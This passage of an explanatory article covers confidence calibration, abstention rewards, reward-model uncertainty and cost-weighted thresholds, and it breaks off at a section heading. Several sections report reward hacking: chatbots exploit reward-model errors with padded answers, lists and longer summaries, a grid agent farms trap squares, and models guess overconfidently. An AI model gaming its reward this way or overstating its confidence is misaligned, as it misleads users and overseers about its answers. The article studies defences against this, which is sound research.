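| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8 | −3 | 0 |

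With a threshold of t = 0.75, the guessing model in the example scores 64 − 36 × 3 = −44 on average, and the model that abstains still scores 60. (The paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Some school and university entrance exams already penalise wrong answers, as do some specialised tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want the same rule in the mainstream tests that developers compete on. Of the ten they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, though its rubric might still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing a falsehood. They also want each test to state the confidence threshold its penalty implies. Otherwise the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of penalty, because a harsh one favours cautious models and a mild one favours models that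 guess more. A model given the threshold can adjust its answers and do well at every level.

Grading explains why models keep guessing, but not why they lack the answers. According to Kalai and colleagues, some errors arise when a model first learns from a large body of text, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. OpenAI's summary of their paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

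### Is the grading really to blame?

Kalai and colleagues prove that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but they do not measure how much of models' guessing it causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats their argument and adds another cause, which is that people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones. Reward models trained on those ratings then give confident answers higher scores. Changing the benchmarks would not fix guessing that comes from this second cause.

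A reward can have just two values without penalising a model for admitting uncertainty. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave a model 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, and it would otherwise have got most of the skipped questions wrong.

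But that reward has the opposite flaw. Abstaining always earns 1, while answering earns p on average, so the best strategy is to abstain whenever there is any doubt. The trained model had not reached that extreme, but harder optimisation could push it closer. A reward between 0 and 1 for abstaining avoids both extremes. If abstaining earns 0.3, the model should answer whenever its confidence is above 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate abstention rewards could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

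A threshold still hides information from the user. At t = 0.75, a model should answer when it is 76% confident and when it is 99% confident, and the two answers may look the same. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, wrong and "I don't know" is too coarse, since errors differ in seriousness and people express doubt in many ways. They defend it as a practical improvement on having no option to abstain.

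### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

A model can instead give an answer along with the probability that it is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this by subtracting a Brier score from the usual reward. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q for the stated confidence, the reward is c − (q − c)². If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out as

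p² − (q − p)².

The second term is smallest when the stated confidence matches the true confidence, q = p. The reward is then p², so choosing the answer most likely to be right also maximizes the reward. A guess with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.01 − 0.81 = −0.8 if it is presented as certain, and 0.01 if it is presented as 10% likely. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward would average 0.1 in both cases.

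Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, an honest answer at 70% confidence earns −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns a perfect 0. Not every proper scoring rule could replace the Brier score. With the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no limit, an honest answer at 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while the deliberately wrong answer would again earn 0.

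The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, which left too little evidence to be sure of the answer. In the next table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. The last two columns give averages over six other tests, covering subjects such as trivia, science and mathematics.

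| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on the right-or-wrong reward had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as a model that always reported 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones. Adding the Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On mathematics, where the researchers trained separate versions, it cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 72.7%.

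With the right-or-wrong reward, calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 as the model's accuracy rose. On the other tests, accuracy barely changed and calibration error increased from 0.40 to 0.46. That increase fits the claim that such rewards encourage overconfidence, but it was modest, and the base model was already badly overconfident.

The model trained with the Brier term also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. When the researchers told it to skip that analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they asked the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to write an uncertainty analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, not from writing the analysis.

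Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and train a second model to predict when the first is right. One such classifier had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA. On mathematics, its error was 0.10, the same as the Brier-trained model's, and it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, the classifier is a second full-sized model, so this approach takes more computing power. Among the versions trained on HotpotQA, the classifier's error on unfamiliar tests was 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the Brier-trained model.

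An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still high. The Brier-trained model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true, so its probabilities added up to more than 1. Damani and colleagues also tried using the stated confidence to choose among several answers to the same question. A vote weighted by confidence worked better than taking the most confident answer, as would be expected if the highest confidence is often an overestimate.

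The main experiments used one small model, and later work has not fully tested whether the results carry over to larger ones. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) used another version of the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, to compare a Brier reward with one based on entropy, a measure of how widely a model's answers are spread. Its Brier reward left out the term for correctness, so the study did not directly replicate the main experiments.

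## Does telling the optimiser how uncertain the reward is reduce reward hacking?

Damani and colleagues trained a language model to give its confidence along with its answer, but the reward models used to train chatbots usually give only a score. Training pushes the chatbot toward high-scoring answers whether the reward model learned from thousands of similar answers or from none. This can lead to reward hacking, where the chatbot earns high rewards by exploiting errors in the reward instead of giving better answers. One proposed remedy is to have the reward model output a distribution over scores, then lower the reward where that distribution is wide.

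### How a single reward steers training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers usually build a reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward, and train it to predict those choices. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and 88% when r₁ is higher by 2.

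These probabilities describe how people would choose, not how much the reward model has learned about the answers. Two answers might have equal rewards because people split evenly on thousands of similar pairs, or because the training data contained nothing like them and the rewards are guesses, and the rewards alone don't show which.

Developers then train the chatbot to maximise

E[r] − β × KL(chatbot, reference model).

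Here r is the reward, and the reference model is usually the chatbot as it was before this stage. The coefficient β sets how strongly moving away from that model is penalised, as λ did in Gans's three-answer example, so training again multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. If a reward is 0.5 too high, the error multiplies that answer's odds against any other by 2.7 at β = 0.5, and by 148 at β = 0.1. The penalty limits the damage, but it is equally strong whether an answer's reward is well understood or a guess.

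*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using a prompt that asks for a brief, practical tip. The chatbot writes four answers, and training pushes it towards those with rewards above the group's average. A short, useful answer gets 8, while a long one that is full of bold type and buzzwords and unlike the training data gets 20. The average is 9, so training pushes the chatbot towards the padded answer and away from the useful one.

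### Where a reward distribution can come from

Developers most often estimate reward uncertainty with an ensemble. They train several reward models from different random starting points and treat their scores as samples from a distribution. The models tend to agree on familiar answers and may differ on unfamiliar ones. But human comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so one model could score every answer 3 points higher than another and still predict the same choices. Developers therefore keep each model's rewards centred near zero so that the spread doesn't include these arbitrary offsets.

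Ensembles of full-sized models also need more memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. Less demanding versions train several small output layers on top of one shared language model, or run a single model repeatedly with random parts switched off.

A Bayesian last layer, which *RewardUQ* (2026) describes in its comparison of methods for measuring reward uncertainty, needs only one model. The language model turns each answer into a list of features z, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Developers estimate a normal distribution over possible weights instead of a single best set. The reward then has a standard deviation of √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where the matrix H adds up the feature differences between the answers in each training pair. The more often the training pairs differed in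 the features that matter for this answer, the lower the uncertainty. A weakness is that a padded answer and a thorough one get the same reward and the same uncertainty if the features do not distinguish them.

Pan and colleagues use quantile regression, training a reward model to output several quantiles with the pinball loss described earlier. They use the median as the reward and the width of a range of quantiles as the uncertainty. They set the width using held-out answers, so that the range contains the true score at least 90% of the time. This guarantee applies to new answers drawn from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Optimisation changes the distribution, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift could make the ranges less reliable.

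To use the uncertainty in training, they multiply each reward's distance from the group average by the fraction from the shrinkage formula, s²/(s² + n²), where s² is the estimated variance of true quality within the group and n² is the noise in that answer's reward. If the padded answer has a wide range, this removes most of the push towards it. But they still measure distance from the plain average of the four rewards, which the padded answer has raised to 9. The useful answer's reward is below that, so training would still push the chatbot away from it.

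### When raters disagree

Ensembles and Bayesian layers try to capture uncertainty that more data would reduce, but disagreement between raters can persist however much data developers collect. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) models this disagreement by giving each answer a distribution of the values that different people, or the same people using different criteria, would give it. One version estimates a mean and a variance. Another assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores, much like a judge's distribution.

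They tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The reward models were not given the criterion used for each pair. Using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, they counted how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one. They also measured how often it picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

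| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same distribution, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking answers by a very low quantile of the learned reward distribution reduced harmful choices. Learning the distribution without ranking this way led to a higher rate of harmful choices than the standard model. An answer that is helpful but dangerous has a split distribution, and its 1% quantile reflects the danger. With the mean-and-variance version, switching to this ranking cut harmful choices from 30.5% to 20.3% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on answers fixed in advance and did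 not train a chatbot against the low quantile, so no optimiser had searched for answers that exploit it.

Optimising a low quantile can also harm minorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose including this information is worth −1 point to 80% of users and 10 points to the others. The average is 1.2 points, so the chatbot should include it. A standard reward model may score the answer higher without it, because the model ranks answers by how often they win comparisons. Using the 1% quantile leads to the same mistake, since it is −1 with the information and 0 without it.

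### A formula for pessimism

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask which single number should replace r in the training objective when the reward is uncertain. Let p be the distribution of the reward for one answer. They imagine an adversary who can replace p with another distribution Q to make the average reward worse, but who must pay for the change. The effective reward is the lowest value the adversary can achieve for

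E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q, p).

To find it, let C = E[e^(−r/β)], with the average taken over p, and define a new distribution Q*(r) = p(r) × e^(−r/β)/C. Dividing by C makes its probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = −β log(Q*(r)/p(r)) − β log C. Substituting this for r turns the adversary's total into

β × KL(Q, Q*) − β log C.

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The adversary therefore does best by choosing Q*, which leaves

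effective reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)].

Three rules that developers were already using to combine an ensemble's scores are special cases of this formula. When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing p, and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst value, and the effective reward is the minimum. If the reward follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E[e^(−r/β)] equals e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the effective reward is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

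Suppose an ensemble of ten reward models scores an unusual answer. Eight models give it 1 and two give it −1, so the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| β | Exact effective reward | Normal formula | Adversary's probability for −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 65% |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.04 | 93% |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.6 | Almost 100% |

The choice of β can decide which answer wins. An answer that all ten members scored 0.3 would lose to this one at β = 5 but beat it at β = 1. The normal formula is a good approximation when β is large. At β = 0.5 it is not pessimistic enough, because it doesn't account for the dissenting scores all being low. At β = 0.1 it is too pessimistic, giving −2.6 although no member scored the answer below −1.

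Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal formula as a default for small ensembles, because the exact one is sensitive to a single low score. Even the variance is hard to estimate from a few members. With five members, the typical error in the estimate is about 71% of the true variance.

The pessimistic version follows from a decision to guard against the worst case, which the mathematics does not require. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, β log E[e^(r/β)], by averaging over the uncertainty with no adversary. At β = 0.5 it scores the unusual answer at 0.89, above its mean reward. They acknowledge that using the same β for the adversary and for the penalty on moving away from the reference model is a simplification, since a developer might want strong protection against one and not the other. Their paper is purely theoretical, so evidence that pessimism works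 has to come from other studies.

### Early experiments with ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested all three rules as Gao and colleagues had tested single reward models, with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Each ensemble had five smaller reward models, trained on the same data from different random starts. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

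The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With clean labels, ensembles raised the final gold score about 30% above the average for single reward models. With flipped labels, the gain was up to about 75%, but the gold score eventually fell when the researchers used the mean of the ensemble's scores. It did not fall when they used the minimum or subtracted a multiple of the variance from the mean. One badly mistaken member can raise the mean, while the other two rules give more weight to members that disagree with it.

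Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline in the gold score, but the researchers had to add a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) to eliminate it. With a single reward model, they needed β = 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. In this experiment, penalising uncertainty let the language model move further from its starting point without a decline in the gold score.

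Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. For each task and model size, they pretrained five language models on general text from different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar answers. But when two with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

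One task was to summarise Reddit posts. The next table shows how often the summaries picked by best-of-n sampling beat those of the original language model, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble used the mean score of its five members.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single, on average | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining | 90.0% |

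Here the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the others. This seems to conflict with Coste and colleagues' results. However, the more cautious rules did slightly better with the smallest reward models on the summarisation task, and Coste and colleagues' main results came from even smaller models, with 44 million parameters. Caution may therefore help more when the individual reward models are noisy.

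### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five kinds of reward hacking that their ensembles did not prevent. About 8% of answers in the human preference data for a helpful assistant were lists, compared with about 50% of the model's answers after reinforcement learning against an ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the researchers trained for factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. The ensemble members all gave these changes higher scores, so disagreement between them did not reveal the problem.

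Ensembles often give useful uncertainty estimates for answers near the boundary between good and bad. But far from the training data, the members may all extend the same pattern, such as a preference for longer summaries, too far.

Reward models can agree closely and still share a large error. Suppose that ten reward models have a shared error with a standard deviation of 1, plus independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging them nearly removes the independent errors, but the average is still typically wrong by about 1.01. The spread between members is only about 0.5, and adding more members would not reveal the shared error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, as an ensemble grows, training converges on the best behaviour for the members' average reward. This is what developers want if the members have no shared bias, but otherwise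 the language model learns the behaviour that the bias favours.

Shared errors can also affect the evaluation. The larger reward model that Eisenstein and colleagues used as a judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When they switched to PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data, they found more reward hacking in the models trained by reinforcement learning. Ensembles still scored better than single reward models with this judge.

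### Newer tests

Some recent studies measure the quality of the uncertainty estimates without using them to train a language model. *RewardUQ* compares two kinds of ensemble, a method that switches off random parts of a model, and a Bayesian last layer. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but not all. The choice of method often mattered less than starting from a language model that already had extensive training on preferences. Larger models were more overconfident, which would make an uncertainty penalty too small.

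All the methods had calibration errors under 0.01 for their upper and lower bounds. But that measure penalises a bound only for being too tight, so a reward model that always gave bounds of 0% and 100% would have an error of zero and give an optimiser no information. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts how often a model is confidently right or confidently wrong.

Pan and colleagues tested whether their ranges identify reliable rewards. On three datasets, they kept the half of the answers with the narrowest ranges and measured how much of the variation in true scores the predicted rewards explained.

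| Dataset | Standard reward model, random half | Best competing method | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35.7% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 56.3% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.0% | 95.5% | 98.5% |

These results suggest that the ranges help separate good predictions from poor ones, though the advantage over the best competitor is small. Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but their reported experiments include no reinforcement learning. They list broader tests of it as future work.

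Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trained agents with an uncertainty penalty, none of them language models. In the main test, an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and each step subtracts 0.1. Each visit to one of three trap squares gives 4 points, but the true objective penalises these visits. The agent with the penalty divides the estimated value of each action by 1 + m + h, where m is the disagreement among five value estimates and h is the disagreement among three simulated human annotators.

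Over the last 100 episodes, a standard agent visited the traps about 4,290 times on average. The cautious agent visited them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. In a separate comparison of the method's parts, the baseline made 16.2 trap visits. Estimating both kinds of uncertainty without acting on them reduced visits only to 13.5. Discounting by the annotators' disagreement alone reduced them to 9, discounting by the value estimates' disagreement alone reduced them to 4, and discounting by both reduced them to about zero.

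The simulated annotators made the task easier. One annotator's rewards had a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so the annotators disagreed most where the agent needed a warning. The reduction to 4 visits without the annotators is therefore better evidence for the method than the result with them.

The cautious agent's mean reward was only 1.23, compared with 165.87 for the standard agent. Singha says this is intentional because most of the difference came from traps. But going straight to the goal would earn about 8 points, so the cautious agent seems to have learned to avoid the traps without learning to reach the goal reliably. Singha also tested simulated walking robots, treating returns well above those of a reference robot as signs of exploitation. The cautious robot's returns stayed near the reference level, but a lower return does not by itself show that a robot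 walks better.

### When the penalty hits the wrong answers

Poor calibration can make an uncertainty penalty favour the less reliable answer. Suppose two answers have mean rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, with true standard deviations of 0.2 and 1. At β = 0.5, the normal formula subtracts the variance, so the effective rewards are 0.96 and −0.2, and the first answer ranks higher. If the reward model swaps the two standard deviations, the effective rewards become 0 and 0.76, which puts the second answer ahead.

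A developer can correct a uniform calibration error by rescaling the penalty. If a reward model doubles every standard deviation, the variances are four times too large, and dividing the penalty by four compensates. Hahami and colleagues suggest that developers who tune the penalty by experiment may be making this correction without realising it. But no single multiplier can fix uncertainty estimates that are too high for some answers and too low for others. Errors shared by the ensemble's members cause this unevenness, because the members' spread is too small for precisely the answers that an optimiser is likely to find.

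Penalising uncertainty can lower the average reward even when the uncertainty estimates are accurate. If the mean rewards are right and the aim is the best average result, a developer needs only the mean. An optimiser that rejects the unusual answer above, with its mean reward of 0.6, for one with a guaranteed reward of 0.3 loses 0.3 on average. A strong penalty also discourages all unfamiliar answers, including some that are better than anything in the training data.

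Pessimism can still improve the average result when the optimiser has picked answers whose estimated rewards are too high, but it is a cruder correction than shrinkage. If answers are worth 0 on average and a noisy estimate puts one at −1, shrinkage moves the estimate up towards 0, since the low score may be bad luck, while a variance penalty moves it further down.

### The optimiser still receives one number

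Each of these methods calculates a reward from a distribution, then gives the optimiser only the result. At β = 0.5, the answer that split the ensemble eight to two has an effective reward of −0.23, and training treats it the same as an answer that all ten members scored at −0.23. The optimiser can raise the effective reward by finding better answers, or by finding ones that every member overrates, such as Eisenstein and colleagues' lists.

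Developers can also use the distribution to decide where they need more evidence. *RewardUQ* describes work in which people compare the answers whose rewards are most uncertain, and Hahami and colleagues cite a method that sends uncertain cases to a stronger language-model judge. Both cost more than applying a formula, and neither would catch an error that the whole ensemble shares. But for the unusual answer, a new comparison could show whether the eight members or the other two were right, which can't be calculated from their ten scores.

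## Should the cutoff be applied last?

A training algorithm needs a single reward for each answer, but a pipeline that ends in a yes-or-no decision can pass its probabilities on and apply the cutoff only when someone has to decide. This is called deferred thresholding.

Suppose a model reads chest X-rays and gives each patient a probability q of having pneumonia. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive, which alarms a healthy patient, and c_FN the cost of a false negative, which misses a sick one. Correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the patient has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c_FP, and clearing the patient has an expected cost of q × c_FN. Flagging is at least as good when

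(1 − q) × c_FP ≤ q × c_FN,

which rearranges to

q ≥ c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN).

If a missed pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. If the hospital later decides it is 19 times as bad, the cutoff becomes 1/(1 + 19) = 0.05.

| Probability of pneumonia | Cutoff of 0.01 | Cutoff of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Clear | Clear |
| 2% | Flag | Clear |
| 4% | Flag | Clear |
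| 30% | Flag | Flag |
| 80% | Flag | Flag |

If the pipeline stored the probabilities, the hospital can make this change by editing one parameter. If it stored only labels, the four flags are identical, so the hospital must run the model again to learn which two to drop, assuming it still has the model and the images. Keeping the old labels would do more harm on average than dropping those two flags. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 19, flagging the patients at 2% and 4% gives an expected total of 1.94 units, while clearing them gives 1.14.

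The formula relies on calibrated probabilities. If only 0.5% of the patients given a 2% probability of pneumonia have it, a 1% cutoff flags people it should clear. Applying the cutoff last also doesn't stop people from responding to it, as lenders did at a credit score of 620.

Stored probabilities are also useful when a disease becomes more common. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction based on Bayes' rule. It multiplies each outcome's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose 1% of patients had pneumonia in the training data but 3% do in a winter clinic. A patient's stored probability of 0.5% becomes about 1.5%, which is above the 1% cutoff. The correction assumes that pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both places.

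With more than two outcomes, one cutoff isn't enough, and the pipeline has to compare the expected harm of each possible action. Suppose a patient's X-ray indicates a 40% chance that the patient is healthy and a 30% chance of each of two infections that need the same drug. If giving the drug needlessly is as bad as withholding it wrongly, the doctor should prescribe it, because the patient has a 60% chance of needing it. A pipeline that kept only the most likely label would report that the patient is healthy.

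### Building the costs into training

Many developers put the costs into training instead. A common training loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. To make missed pneumonias matter more, a developer can multiply this loss by 99 for every image that shows pneumonia. If the true probability is q, the prediction that minimises the expected weighted loss is

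99q/(99q + 1 − q).

| True probability | Best prediction under the weighted loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 20% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% |

A true probability of 1% becomes a prediction of 50%, so the usual cutoff of 0.5 flags the same patients as a cutoff of 0.01 did before. Gans points out that the two methods therefore lead to the same decisions if the model learns the same things either way. A developer can also reverse the formula to recover the original probabilities. The choice matters because changing the loss also changes what the model learns.

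Autor and colleagues tested this with 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one of several conditions or no finding. They trained one set of neural networks with a 99-to-1 weight on a chosen condition and another set without weights, then applied the formula to the second set's predictions. They ran each version five times and repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs.

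The next table gives averages over the five runs. The first set of networks trained on the weighted loss, for which lower is better. Classification utility counts correct labels, with the chosen class weighted 99 times as heavily, and higher is better.

| Class with extra weight | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights afterwards | Utility, weights in training | Utility, weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
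| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (hazy areas in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the weights after training gave a lower weighted loss in every case, even though the other networks had trained on that loss. For every class except infiltration, the worst of the five runs with later weighting beat the best run with weighted training. In the pneumonia test, however, networks trained without weights did worse than the weighted ones if their predictions were not adjusted afterwards.

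The gains in utility are less certain. Two of the conditions showed no change, and for pneumonia the worst run with later weighting only tied the best run with weighted training, at 0.296. Only about 0.3% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, which implies roughly 55 such images in the test set, so a few images could change the result. The researchers also reported each run at the point in training where it scored best on the test images. This inflates both methods' scores but probably affects the comparison between them less.

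The effect also seems to depend on the number of classes. An earlier study by three of the same researchers, with only two classes (pneumonia and no pneumonia), found a difference that was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. A hospital that needs one yes-or-no answer may therefore lose little by training with weights, though it would have to adjust or retrain the model whenever it changed how heavily it weighs each kind of error.

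### Why heavy weights can weaken learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating how a loss rewards learning about the images from how it rewards choosing what to predict. A 99-to-1 weight rewards the right choices. But under that weight, the best prediction is 96% for a patient whose true probability of pneumonia is 20%, and 99% for one at 50%. These predictions are so close that learning to tell the two patients apart barely reduces the loss. If only pneumonia images counted, the best prediction would be 100% for everyone, and learning about the images wouldn't reduce the loss at all.

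Suppose a model cannot yet tell apart two equally common groups of patients, so it gives both the best single prediction. The table shows how much the expected loss falls once the model learns to separate them.

| True probabilities in the two groups | Fall in the ordinary loss | Fall in the weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 13% | 7% |
| 0.1% and 3% | 11% | 25% |

The weighted loss gives less reward for separating patients at 20% from those at 60%, but more for separating patients at 0.1% from those at 3%. With a cutoff of 1%, only the second distinction affects who gets flagged, so the weights direct learning towards the patients who matter for the decision. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted loss gives more reward at extreme probabilities, and that weighting could work well where the early stages of learning are easy. A network may need to learn the broad differences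 between sick and healthy lungs before it can learn the fine ones, and heavy weights reduce the reward for that early step.

The experiments fit this explanation but do not prove it. The researchers scaled the weights so that an untrained model would start with the same loss under either method, so a simple difference in the size of the loss cannot explain the results. But each of the roughly 190 pneumonia images in the training set counted 99 times, so chance features of a few images could have had a large influence. A related explanation from classical statistics is that unweighted estimates are often more precise. Autor and colleagues object that unweighted training should then have done better even without the later correction. But uncorrected predictions estimate a different quantity, so their poor results do not rule out added noise as part of the cause.

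### Gans's separation theorem

Gans asks when it is better to learn probabilities first and apply preferences afterwards, whatever decision the probabilities will serve. He considers yes-or-no outcomes and describes a trained model by the spread of calibrated probabilities it can give to different cases. A model that gives every patient the average risk has learned nothing, and one that correctly gives every patient 0 or 1 has learned everything. His theorem has three premises:

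- Learning frictions: training minimises the expected loss plus a cost of learning, which stands for limited data, limited model size and penalties on complexity.
- Diminishing value of information: building preferences into the loss lowers the reward for learning, and lowers it most for the most informative models.
- Comparability: if a developer trains one model with preferences and one without, one of them gives a blurred version of the other's information, or they are equally informative.

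The proof is short. Let A be the model trained without preferences and B the model trained with them. Write H₀ for the expected loss without preferences, H₁ for the expected loss with them, and C for the cost of learning. Each model is the best one for its own training objective, so

H₀(A) + C(A) ≤ H₀(B) + C(B)

H₁(B) + C(B) ≤ H₁(A) + C(A).

Adding the two lines cancels the learning costs and leaves

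H₁(B) − H₀(B) ≤ H₁(A) − H₀(A).

If B were more informative than A, the diminishing value of information would make the left side larger than the right, which is a contradiction. Because A and B are comparable, A must be at least as informative as B. Since the value of a decision is convex in the probabilities behind it, A is at least as good as B for every decision.

In one of Gans's examples, the model divides patients into a group with no risk and a group at higher risk. Suppose 20% of all patients are sick, and the learning cost is such that the higher-risk group has a 70% probability of illness when training ignores preferences. If training includes preferences that halve the reward for learning, the model puts more patients in that group, and the group's probability of illness drops to 45%. A hospital with a 50% cutoff would flag the group at 70% but not at 45%. Lowering the cutoff below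 45% would flag the larger group, including many healthy patients whom the first model would have cleared.

Without learning frictions, the two methods perform equally well, because the model learns everything it can in both cases. Comparability is harder to satisfy, because one model's information must be a blurred version of the other's. This condition fails if model A separates patients at 20% risk from those at 60%, while model B separates patients at 0.1% from those at 3%. The theorem then does not apply, and a hospital with a cutoff of 1% could prefer B.

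Gans also warns that common choices of weights can violate the diminishing value of information. With the logarithmic loss, the premise holds only if neither weight is above 1. Multiplying both weights by the same number leaves the best prediction unchanged, but it makes the loss larger or smaller relative to the cost of learning. His formulas give the following results for three versions of the same 99-to-1 ratio:

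| Weight on pneumonia | Weight on no pneumonia | Reward for learning, compared with no weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/99 | Lower at every probability |
| 1.98 | 0.02 | Higher below 1%, lower above it |
| 99 | 1 | Higher at every probability |

The theorem covers only the weights of 1 and 1/99. With weights of 99 and 1, the same proof shows the reverse, that the weighted model is at least as informative as the unweighted one if the two are comparable. Changing how fast the model learns or how strongly training penalises complexity could undo much of the difference between these versions, so neither is clearly the right one to analyse. The theorem shows how weights can destroy information, but developers need experiments to find out whether their own weights do.

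### When people find probabilities hard to use

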